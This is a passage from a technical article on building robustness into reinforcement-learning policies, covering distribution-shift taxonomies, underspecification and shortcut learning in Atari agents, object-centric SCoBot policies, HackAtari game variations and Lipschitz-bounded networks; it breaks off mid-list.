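# Building robustness into reinforcement learning policies through architecture, objectives and training

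## What it means for a trained policy to be robust and well prioritised

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays Go or steers a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to actions and is now usually a neural network. A policy can perform very well on the task it practised and still fail when the lighting changes or the floor turns slippery. A robust policy keeps working under changes like these.

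The usual mathematical model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run through the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted, is the return:

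$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Often the agent cannot see the full state and has to act on an observation of it, such as a camera image.

The expected return is an average over the episodes that the training environment produces, and over no others. A manoeuvre that would be disastrous on ice costs nothing in a simulator without ice. Researchers make this precise by adding a context $c$ to the MDP, a setting that stays fixed within an episode and varies between episodes. The context might be the friction of the road, the seed that generates a game level or, in an example from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the patient whom a medical policy treats. If $R(\pi, c)$ is the expected return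 of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, then training raises

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{train}}\,[R(\pi, c)],$$

whereas the person who uses the policy wants the same average over the contexts that turn up in use. A zero-shot test estimates that second average by running the policy in new contexts with no further training. In Procgen, a suite of video games with generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full range.

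A policy's average reward on its training environments can differ greatly from its average on unseen ones. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grid mazes, where the best possible reward was 2.1 per maze. Every group reached the optimal reward in training. On unseen mazes, scores rose with the number of training mazes, and agents trained on only 10 did badly at every level of difficulty. In a second experiment, they flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes, so that what an agent learned there about good and bad objects could not help it elsewhere. With few mazes, agents still reached near-optimal training reward, which was possible only by memorising.

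### What can change, and when

Researchers use words like "distribution shift" loosely, and a claim of robustness means little until one knows what changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction. The probability of a state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$ occurring together splits into five factors:

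$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

A shift is a change in the mechanism behind at least one of them.

- **Initial state**, $p(s)$ at the start of an episode: a car that practised on motorways now starts on a road with roundabouts.
- **Observation mechanism**, $p(o \mid s)$: someone moves the camera, or a sensor becomes noisy.
- **Policy implementation**, $p(a \mid s, o)$: the same network runs with rounded numbers (quantisation), with some connections removed (pruning) or on other hardware, and so picks different actions.
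- **Transition dynamics**, $p(s' \mid s, a)$: the floor is slicker, and the same motor command carries the robot further.
- **Reward mechanism**, $p(r \mid s, a, s')$: the same event now earns a different reward.

Some of the classifications are surprising. Noise added to a motor command after the policy has chosen it counts as a change of dynamics, because $a$ stands for the action before the noise. A repainted background counts as a change of initial state, because the camera still works the same way. Other work puts changes to executed actions in a separate category, so it is better to go by what an experiment changed than by its label.

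Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish a shift from a change in the data. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, every observation differs but no shift has occurred. If the obstacles start moving randomly instead, the dynamics have shifted. A shift can also leave the agent's initial observations just as frequent as before. Suppose 70% of an agent's episodes begin in the left half of a room, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later only 30% begin there, and a new camera swaps left and right. The agent still sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes, although two mechanisms have changed, and its observations may not reveal this until it moves.

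The other half of the description is when the shift happens, which may be between training and use, during use, or both. A zero-shot test suits changes that come before use. When conditions change during use and the agent can keep learning, how quickly it recovers also matters, so the same researchers ran Gridworld experiments on agents that kept learning after a change.

Naming the changed component matters in practice. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for PIE-G, a method for control from images, on simulated robot-hand tasks. Its success rate was about 86% in training conditions, 60% after severe changes of colour and 16% after severe changes of camera view, so a paper that tested only colour would have made PIE-G look robust. The training figure is approximate because they read it off published learning curves, but no plausible reading error could explain differences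 this large.

### Why the training score does not settle which policy comes out

Many policies can usually earn the top score in training, so which one training produces is partly a matter of chance. Similarly, $(4, 6)$ and $(9, 1)$ both satisfy $x + y = 10$, but they give different values for $2x + y$, 14 and 19, and the original equation doesn't determine which is right.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which predictor it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. They studied supervised learning (prediction from labelled examples) and found that predictors with matching test scores behaved differently in stress tests in computer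 vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record modelling.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task depends on, as when a policy plays Pong by tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. D'Amour and colleagues point out that shortcuts arise in two ways. Sometimes the cue carries extra information in the training data. For example, surgeons draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and a classifier that ignores the ink is less accurate, so every well-trained classifier will use it and fail in the same way on unmarked skin. In other cases the training data do not distinguish the cue from the feature the task depends on, and runs that differ only in their seed can learn different shortcuts. Retraining a few times and comparing the failures therefore helps to tell the two cases apart. If every run fails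 in the same way, using the shortcut probably improves training performance, and the data need to change. If the runs fail differently, the training procedure needs a further constraint that favours the intended solution.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that one-shot prediction lacks. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training selects the map strategy. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it succeeds with fewer than 95% of them, peeking would have been better. Training would then have favoured the policy that generalises worse, which is a bigger problem than a tie between policies that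 score equally well in training.

A related experiment used a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name it. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent tries again on the same picture. DQN, a standard algorithm, produced a policy that kept giving the same wrong answer on an unfamiliar picture. Two simple variants, one that guessed at random after a miss and one that worked through its next most likely answers, matched DQN's training performance and did better on new pictures. Once the agent has mastered the training pictures, it never misses on them, so what it would do after a miss doesn't affect its training return.

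The sharpest recent demonstration comes from Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Their agent is a taxi in a small grid world that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy, trained 100 neural networks to imitate it from different random seeds, and then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, to compare the networks exactly. Eighty-two of them behaved identically and completed all five jobs with certainty. The researchers took five networks with identical behaviour and asked for more jobs. The probability of finishing was:

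| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |

No test on five jobs could have distinguished network 2 from network 3. The networks learned by imitation rather than from reward, so the result may not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. But training on reward probably leaves, if anything, more room for policies to differ, because imitation specifies the right action in each state while reward constrains only the total. A majority vote among the five networks finished seven jobs with certainty but always failed at eight, where network 2 alone still had some chance of finishing.

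Good performance under one shift does not guarantee that a policy is robust. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that when the training data fit more than one solution, a supervised model may do well on one set of unfamiliar data by accident and fail on the next.

### Level and drop

Suppose we give two policies the same zero-shot test. Policy A scores 100 in training conditions and 60 under the shift, while Policy B scores 50 and 48.

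| Measure | A | B | Question to use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal performance | 100 | 50 | How good is the policy if nothing changes? |
| Return under the shift | 60 | 48 | Which policy should run under this shift? |
| Drop | 40 | 2 | How far can one trust the training score as a forecast? |
| Relative drop | 40% | 4% | The same, when tasks have different scales |

B is far steadier, but A is still the better choice for anyone who expects exactly this shift, in any mixture of normal and shifted episodes, because A scores higher in both. B could do better under a harsher shift than the one tested. If both scores fell in proportion to severity, they would be equal at about 1.3 times the tested severity, with both policies near 47. But that is an extrapolation, and the underdetermined taxi networks show how abruptly scores can fall.

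The 2021 survey calls the drop in performance from training to test conditions the generalisation gap. It recommends reporting test performance first, with the gap as a supplement, but allows that a user may prefer a smaller gap when assurance about performance in use matters more than a high average. It also notes that a policy that acts at random has almost no gap, because it scores about the same everywhere.

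Real benchmarks contain pairs like A and B. Wibowo and colleagues compare two methods that learn from images in CARLA, a driving simulator. SRM's return fell from about 92 in training to 45 in the hardest weather, a loss of 51%, while DrQ's fell from about 38 to 23, a loss of 40%. DrQ is more robust by relative drop, but SRM's return in the hardest weather is still nearly twice as high.

### Keeping goals in order

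Neither measure shows whether a policy has its priorities right. A policy is well prioritised if it serves its goals in the intended order of importance when conditions or needs change. For example, a warehouse robot should above all avoid hitting people, then keep enough charge to get home, and only then deliver parcels. If it can't do all three, it should give up deliveries first, and it should run out of charge rather than hit someone.

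A single reward can express such an order of priorities in training but not elsewhere. For example, a warehouse robot might earn 1 point per parcel and lose 100 per collision. If it takes a short cut along a footpath, it causes one collision every 20 hours and so loses an average of 5 points an hour. In the training warehouse the short cut allows 3 more parcels an hour, so the policy with the highest return avoids it. In a busier warehouse it allows 8 more, so the best policy under the same reward takes the short cut and hits someone every 20 hours. Its score rises even though it no longer puts safety first. By contrast, a robot that slows down on a wet floor, delivers half as many parcels and hits nobody loses half its score but keeps its priorities.

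Needs can change while the warehouse stays the same. A robot with a nearly flat battery ought to charge before it fetches another parcel, but a policy whose battery never ran low in training has had no chance to learn this. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills under a shift but pursues an unintended goal, is another fault. It differs from the footpath robot's fault because that robot does exactly what it is rewarded for. To check priorities, one has to record collisions, flat batteries and parcels separately under each shift and see which got worse first, because their sum doesn't show this.

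### Three places to build robustness in, and the alternative

Built-in robustness comes from a designer's choices about the network, the objective or the training regime, and there is early evidence for each. For the network, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the choice of convolutional architecture and of regularisation (penalties and noise that discourage memorising) significantly improved results on unseen levels of CoinRun, a generated platform game. For the training regime, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports good generalisation once simulated training environments were diverse enough, and more overfitting when agents observed natural data. The kind of variety matters, though, as Zhang and colleagues found that random starting positions and randomly repeated actions, both common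 in evaluation, did not reliably prevent or even detect overfitting.

Ghosh and colleagues argue for changing the objective because no choice of network can fully solve the zookeeper's problem. In their view, the fault lies in maximising return as if the training environments were the only ones. They propose instead maximising average return over all the environments that remain possible given what the agent has seen. Under that objective, the robot should peek if it expects to misread too many maps. They approximated the objective with an ensemble of policies and report significant gains on several Procgen games. Much of this work is years old, but the problem remains. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of 17 robust algorithms under 273 perturbation settings, still finds substantial gaps.

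The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which means analysing a policy after training to find out why it acts as it does. A saliency map, for instance, ranks the inputs by how strongly a small change in each would alter the network's output. Because the analysis does not change the policy, it improves robustness only if somebody spots a shortcut and then retrains or repairs the policy.

Underdetermination also complicates the use of saliency rankings to explain a policy. When Gross and colleagues computed these rankings for 82 taxi networks that had learned the same behaviour, the second most important input was the fuel level in some networks and the taxi's horizontal position in others. Both rankings are valid accounts of that behaviour, and the researchers ask which explanation one should trust. They leave open how such rankings relate to particular shifts, so for now the networks have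 to be tested on seven jobs to find out which can manage that many.

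## Policies that act on objects and named concepts instead of pixels

One way to make a policy more robust is to change its input. A typical policy for Atari video games receives the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 brightness values. Training does not favour the pixels that show the ball over any other pattern that predicts the right move. An object-centric policy instead receives a short list of objects and their properties, such as "ball, x = 80, y = 112". This shorter, more meaningful input might leave fewer shortcuts to learn, and people can read it to look for any that remain.

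### From the screen to an action

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces agents of this kind, called Successive Concept Bottleneck agents (SCoBots). A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities that all information must pass through to reach the output. SCoBots have two of these layers in a row and turn a screen into an action in three steps.

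1. **Extract the objects.** An extractor lists each object with its class (player, ball, enemy), its position now and one step earlier, its height and width, its colour and its orientation.
2. **Compute relations.** A fixed set of functions takes one or two objects and returns numbers, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the velocity of one.
3. **Choose the action.** A selector maps these numbers to a move.

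If $\omega$ is the extractor, $\mu$ the relation step and $\rho$ the selector, the whole policy is

$$\pi(s) = \rho(\mu(\omega(s))).$$

Suppose that in Pong the agent's paddle is at height 100 and the ball is at 112, up from 108 one timestep ago. The second step computes a vertical distance of 12 and an upward velocity of 4, and a sensible selector then moves the paddle up.

The selector starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. Delfosse and colleagues train it with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They then train a decision tree to copy the network, because people can read a tree as a series of yes-or-no questions. In the game Skiing, one path through the tree ends in "go right" because the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

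Trees need the relation step more than networks do. Each test in a tree compares one number with one threshold, but whether the ball is above the paddle depends on two heights. A tree given only the heights has to approximate the comparison with many tests (is the paddle below 40, is the ball above 40, and so on), while a tree given their difference needs only one. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree-based agents got worse on six of nine games. The network-based agents got noticeably worse only on Seaquest, since a network can compute differences itself.

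### The Pong shortcut and its repair

A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21. After 20 million frames of training, the SCoBot with all its concepts scored 17.2 on average over three seeds. A PPO agent that learned from pixels scored 16.4, and a human reference player 14.6.

The decision tree showed that the agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the steadier signal.

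Delfosse and colleagues tested the suspicion by changing the game. In one version the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in another it stands still after each return. With the opponent hidden, both the SCoBot and the pixel agents fell to the level of a random policy, which scores about −20.7 in ordinary Pong. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. They highlighted both paddles and the ball as influential, as expected from a policy that plays Pong properly, but did not show how the policy used them.

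To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects so that the selector could not use it. The new agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before. It could also play when the opponent was invisible, though the researchers plot those scores without tabulating them. The new agent also lacked some other concepts, such as colour, but their absence is unlikely to explain the recovery, which depends on not needing the opponent.

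The deletion did not lower the training score in Pong, so training does not determine which policy an agent learns in this game. A policy that follows the ball and one that follows the paddle both earn about 17 points. Yet pixel agents and SCoBots both learned to follow the paddle, which suggests that this policy is easier to learn.

Hiding the opponent prevents the agent from aiming away from it. This agent won by returning steep shots that the built-in opponent rarely catches, so a better opponent might beat it. Agents trained with a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either, so changing the objective can fix the same fault without hiding anything.

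People could see from the readable tree which change to test. Pong had been a standard test for years, yet Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown. Somebody might still have thought of hiding the opponent without the tree. Even with it, a person had to judge that the opponent's paddle was the wrong thing to look at, because in other games, such as Boxing, the opponent's position is central.

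Pruning concepts can also hurt performance. The Boxing agent scored 97.1 with all its concepts but 69.0 after the researchers removed those they thought unnecessary, including the boxers' previous positions. The pixel agent scored 90.3.

In Kangaroo, the problem was the reward. A mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents stay on the bottom floor and punch. With named objects, the researchers could reward progress towards the joey in a few extra lines of code, and the agent trained with this reward completed the level. In Skiing, an agent rewarded for staying close to the next pair of flags stopped between them. With an added reward for speed, the guided agents averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for SCoBots without guidance and −4,336 for a human. These repairs show how easily people can intervene on named concepts,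 though they involve the objective as much as the network.

### Making the games easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran the same kind of test on many games, because one game is weak evidence for a general claim about shortcuts. They looked for changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder, for a player who understands it, so that a policy's failure couldn't be blamed on added difficulty.

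The HackAtari tool changes Atari games while they run. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites the console's memory. To make the Pong opponent lazy, it checks the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value.

HackAtari has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The experiments used 17 games for which trained agents were publicly available, with one to four variations each. The main text gives the total number of variations as both 30 and 32, and the appendix lists 32. The pixel agents came from six algorithms: DQN and its relatives C51, MDQN and i-DQN, as well as PPO and IMPALA, which gathers experience with many copies of the policy in parallel. Most had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. Every test was zero-shot, with 30 episodes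 for each agent and game.

The researchers also recruited people through the online platform Prolific. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes, then played a variation for another 15. There were 15 games with one variation each. The main text gives two participant counts, 128 and 134. According to the appendix, 160 people finished the study, and the researchers kept 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble.

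To compare scores across games, they measured the change in performance as

$$\text{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|},$$

where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ the score of a random policy, in the new and old versions of the game. In Pong, PPO fell from 18 to −15 and a random policy gets −20.6 in both versions. PPO's margin over random play therefore shrank from 38.6 to 5.6, a change of −85%.

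Some of the raw scores:

| Change to the game | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after its return | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
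| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Every type of agent did significantly worse across the variations as a whole. IMPALA, the most robust pixel agent, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The same calculation on the published scores gives 13 of 15 for PPO. People improved on 13 games, mostly by a wide margin, but did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man.

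One of IMPALA's ten losses results only from how the measure is calculated. Its Bowling score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scores about 90 in the easier version, so the rise counts as a loss under the formula.

SCoBots lost the least, about 20% of their human-normalised score, which is 0 for random play and 1 for an expert. The tree-based SCoBots lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more, but its average stayed above the expert's even in the altered games. That average leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so IMPALA's zeros on four games have little effect on it. The choice between the two again depends on whether the score in the altered games or the size of the drop matters more.

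### How far the comparison with people goes

The gap between people and agents is large, but the study's design widens it in several ways. People always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, so some of their improvement may be ordinary learning. They also had 15 minutes to get used to the change, while the agents' policies were frozen. The researchers picked the 15 variations because they expected people to cope with them and most agents failed on them, so the count of 10 in 15 doesn't estimate how often IMPALA would fail on an arbitrary easy change.

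Some agents improved when the flying enemies in Star Gunner held still, a variation not among the 15. IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031.

Another weakness is the inference Blüml and colleagues draw from a collapse in performance, that agents which fail on easier games learned shortcuts. An earlier experiment by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, provides a useful control because it also trained PPO agents on the variations themselves.

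| Variation | Original game | Variation, without training on it | Variation, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, PPO can master the variation, so the failure in the middle column comes from what the policy learned in the original game. In Pong the policy clearly learned the shortcut, and in Ms. Pac-Man it probably memorised a route. The new maze is not necessarily harder for people, who averaged 6,149 points there in this experiment against 4,592 in the original, unlike those in the 2025 study, whose scores fell.

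The last two rows differ because PPO scored nothing even after training on the easier version. Taking the monkeys out of Kangaroo removes the agent's main source of points. Only fruit and a joey on the top floor remain, and a random policy scores 0 in this version, so training has no reward to learn from. A person knows from the start that the kangaroo should climb. The zeros show that the original agent never learned to reach the joey, which is a serious fault in its priorities, but the cause is the reward and the difficulty of exploring rather than a misleading cue on the screen.

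### Architecture or algorithm

Blüml and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture, or how a policy derives its action, helps more than changing the algorithm. They cite SCoBots, which had the smallest loss, and IMPALA.

IMPALA cannot support this claim because it has both a larger network than the other pixel agents and a different algorithm, which changes how it gathers experience and corrects for experience from slightly outdated copies of the policy. The researchers credit its robustness to the algorithm, specifically the correction, parallel data collection and smoother updates.

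The paper's inconsistent description of PPO's network makes the comparison harder to interpret. According to the main text, PPO uses the same older, simpler network as DQN, but the training appendix describes one in the style of IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, PPO did worse than IMPALA despite having a similar network, which would be evidence that the algorithm explains the difference. If the main text is right, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the network. Training IMPALA's network with PPO's algorithm, and PPO's network with IMPALA's algorithm, on the same number of frames would settle the question.

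DQN, C51, MDQN and i-DQN can be compared more cleanly because they use the same network. All four did badly overall, which fits the claim that the algorithm matters little, but they failed on different games. When the fish in Fishing Derby swapped sides, DQN's score fell from 32 to −90, while i-DQN's fell only from 32 to 20. When the cars in Freeway were parked at the edge of the road, MDQN's score rose from 34 to 40, while i-DQN's fell from 33 to 0. Whether a policy survives a particular change may therefore depend on the algorithm or on chance differences between training runs, and three seeds are too few to tell which.

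The comparison between pixels and objects has the firmest footing, because all the object-based agents used PPO.

### Why objects help with colour and seldom with gameplay

The construction protects the policy against colour changes. Suppose two screens $s$ and $s'$ differ only in colour. If the extractor finds the same objects in both and leaves colour out of the list, then $\omega(s) = \omega(s')$, and so $\pi(s) = \pi(s')$ whatever the policy has learned.

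Robustness to colour changes depends on both how objects are detected and which of their properties the policy uses. The extractor behind the SCoBots reads positions from the game's memory, so colour changes don't affect it. A detector that works from camera images could fail on a red boxer if it had only seen white ones. Someone also has to remove colour from the properties the policy can use. Delfosse and colleagues did so by hand for all nine of their games, but in Ms. Pac-Man a policy needs colour to tell vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones.

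A change in gameplay alters the list itself. The selector then receives combinations of positions and speeds that it never saw in training, such as ice floes with zero velocity, and there is no more reason to expect it to handle them well than a pixel network. A policy can also learn shortcuts from meaningful inputs, as the Pong agent did when it used the distance to the wrong object.

Blüml and colleagues trained two agents that show this contrast, using simplified images halfway between pixels and object lists. One agent sees the objects on a blank background (object masks), and the other sees only where the objects are (binary masks).

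| Change to the game | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Boxing: boxers swap positions | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 | 96 → −65 |
| River Raid: new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| River Raid: restricted firing | 16,186 → 933 | 7,948 → 523 | 7,958 → 1,677 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 |

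In River Raid, the binary-mask agent scores half as much as the pixel agent before the recolouring but about 20 times as much after it. The mask agents trained on 40 million frames rather than 200 million, which may explain the lower initial score. With restricted firing, neither type of input helps much. When the boxers swap positions, the pixel agent is the only one of the three that still wins.

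Pong is an exception among the gameplay changes, since both mask agents kept most of their score against the lazy opponent. They apparently relied on the opponent's paddle less than the pixel agent did, although the masks don't hide it. Object input can therefore steer training away from a gameplay shortcut by chance, but only deleting the opponent from the input rules this one out.

### Rules and mixtures of experts

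Like decision trees, logical rules are a readable way to choose an action. One such rule is "if an enemy is close and on the left, move right". It covers any enemy, so it still applies when there are five enemies instead of two, whereas a network with a fixed list of inputs has none for the extra three. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier work in which rule-based policies transferred to environments with different numbers and types of objects. Their own comparison includes trees and networks but not logical rules, so it doesn't show how rules would perform on the easier games.

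Robots pose another problem, because a motor command is a continuous quantity and a tree can only pick from a fixed menu. Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, in *SMOSE*, use a mixture of experts. Their policy consists of eight simple controllers and a router that picks one of them at every step:

$$\pi(s) = \theta_m \cdot s, \qquad m = \text{the largest entry of } \Theta \cdot s.$$

Here $s$ is a list of measurements of the robot's body, each $\theta_m$ is a table of weights for one controller, and $\Theta$ is the router's table. Every motor command is a weighted sum of named measurements, so a person can see from the weights which measurement drives which motor. The training objective penalizes uneven use of the controllers, since otherwise the router may send everything to one or two of them.

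Vincze and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots. On the two-legged walker, the policy reached an average return of 4,224, against 4,358 for a conventional network trained with the same algorithm, SAC. The policy used 360 weights per decision, while the network had 73,484. On the swimmer, it reached only 45, while readable controllers from earlier work reached about 280.

These scores come from the conditions in which the policies trained, so they show that a readable policy can perform well, but not whether it is robust. As long as the router keeps selecting the same linear controller, a tiny change in the measurements cannot make the motor command jump. But at the border between two controllers, a tiny change can switch from one to the other, and the command can jump.

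### What an extractor costs

All the Atari results above depend on knowledge that people supplied by hand. Researchers had to find, for each game, which memory cells hold which object. This takes care because, for example, Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places and overwrites any change to one of them. For SCoBots, people also chose the relation functions, decided which concepts to delete in each game, and wrote extra rewards for some games. Pixel policies need none of this, and the same code runs on every game.

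Pruning also shortens training. The number of object pairs grows quickly with the number of objects (20 objects make 190 pairs), and each pair has its own distances. Unpruned SCoBots took 12 hours and 27 minutes to train on average, compared with 10 hours and 47 minutes for pixel agents and 7 hours and 35 minutes for pruned SCoBots. On Kangaroo, the unpruned version took over 21 hours.

Outside a game, a policy can't read object positions from memory, and learned detectors make mistakes. To imitate these mistakes, Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors to each position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents with a neural selector learned about as well as they did without these errors on every game except Kangaroo. But the agents trained with the errors, so the test does not measure what happens when a detector gets worse after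 training. In the group's earlier work, performance dropped when a learned extractor replaced the memory reader at test time.

Some important parts of a game are not objects. Delfosse and colleagues note that their list of objects does not yet capture a maze's layout of walls and paths. This fits the result on the changed Ms. Pac-Man maze, where the six object-based agents in the 2025 study scored between 90 and 548, compared with between 3,620 and 6,211 in the original.

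## Limiting how much a policy reacts to small changes in its input

An object list keeps irrelevant pixels away from a policy, but its entries can still be slightly wrong. A detector may place the ball three pixels too high, and a robot's joint sensor may drift. If the policy reacts sharply, a small observation error causes a large error in the action, as when the router in SMOSE switches from one linear controller to another. Designers can build a limit into the network, which holds whatever happens in training, or add a penalty to the objective, which discourages sharp reactions near the states the agent visits.

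### A limit that certifies a decision

The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound of $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|,$$

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which this holds. The bars stand for a distance, usually the Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$). The function $f(x) = 3x$ has a constant of 3. A controller that switches from full torque left to full torque right at a certain angle has no finite constant, because an arbitrarily small change of angle can reverse the torque.

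A Lipschitz bound gives a guarantee for a single decision. Suppose a network assigns a value $Q(s, a)$ to each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest value, $a^*$, which leads the runner-up by a gap $g$. Suppose also that each value is $L$-Lipschitz in the observation. An error $\delta$ in the observation can then lower the value of $a^*$ by at most $L\|\delta\|$ and raise the value of any other action by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so

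$$Q(s+\delta, a^*) - Q(s+\delta, a) \ge g - 2L\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as $\|\delta\| < g/(2L)$. The bound $g/(2L)$ is called the certified radius, and no error smaller than it can change the action. With $g = 0.6$ and $L = 3$, the radius is 0.1. If $L$ bounds the change in all the values together, rather than in each one separately, the same reasoning gives a larger radius of $g/(\sqrt{2}L)$, or about 0.14.

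The radius depends on the ratio of the gap $g$ to the sensitivity $L$. Halving every value the network outputs halves both and leaves the radius at 0.1. A tight bound on $L$ therefore helps only if training can still find a policy whose best actions beat the alternatives by a clear margin, which depends on the method used to impose the bound.

### Building the limit into the layers

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so designers work with an upper bound. A typical network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix, with activation functions that never increase the distance between two inputs. A linear layer can stretch a distance by a factor of at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its matrix. The whole network can therefore stretch a distance by a factor of at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

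Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that the product of the norms is 1, and then multiplies the network's output by a constant to set whatever bound the designer wants.

The product of the layers' norms can greatly overstate the network's true sensitivity. Suppose one layer doubles signal 1 and halves signal 2, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both signals unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is $2 \times 2 = 4$. After spectral normalisation, the two layers together shrink both signals to a quarter, although a bound of 1 would allow them to pass at full strength. In a deep network, this loss can make the policy respond too weakly to its input to play well.

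Direct parameterisations avoid some of this loss. They express the weights through a formula that satisfies the bound for any values of its free parameters, so ordinary gradient steps can never break it. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared spectral normalisation with three alternatives:

- **AOL** (almost orthogonal Lipschitz) rescales each column of the weight matrix separately, which tends to bring the singular values close to 1.
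- **Cayley** starts from any square matrix $P$, computes $A = P - P^\top$ and uses the weights $W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$. These weights rotate or reflect a signal without stretching or shrinking it in any direction.
- **Sandwich** limits a layer together with its activation function $\sigma$:

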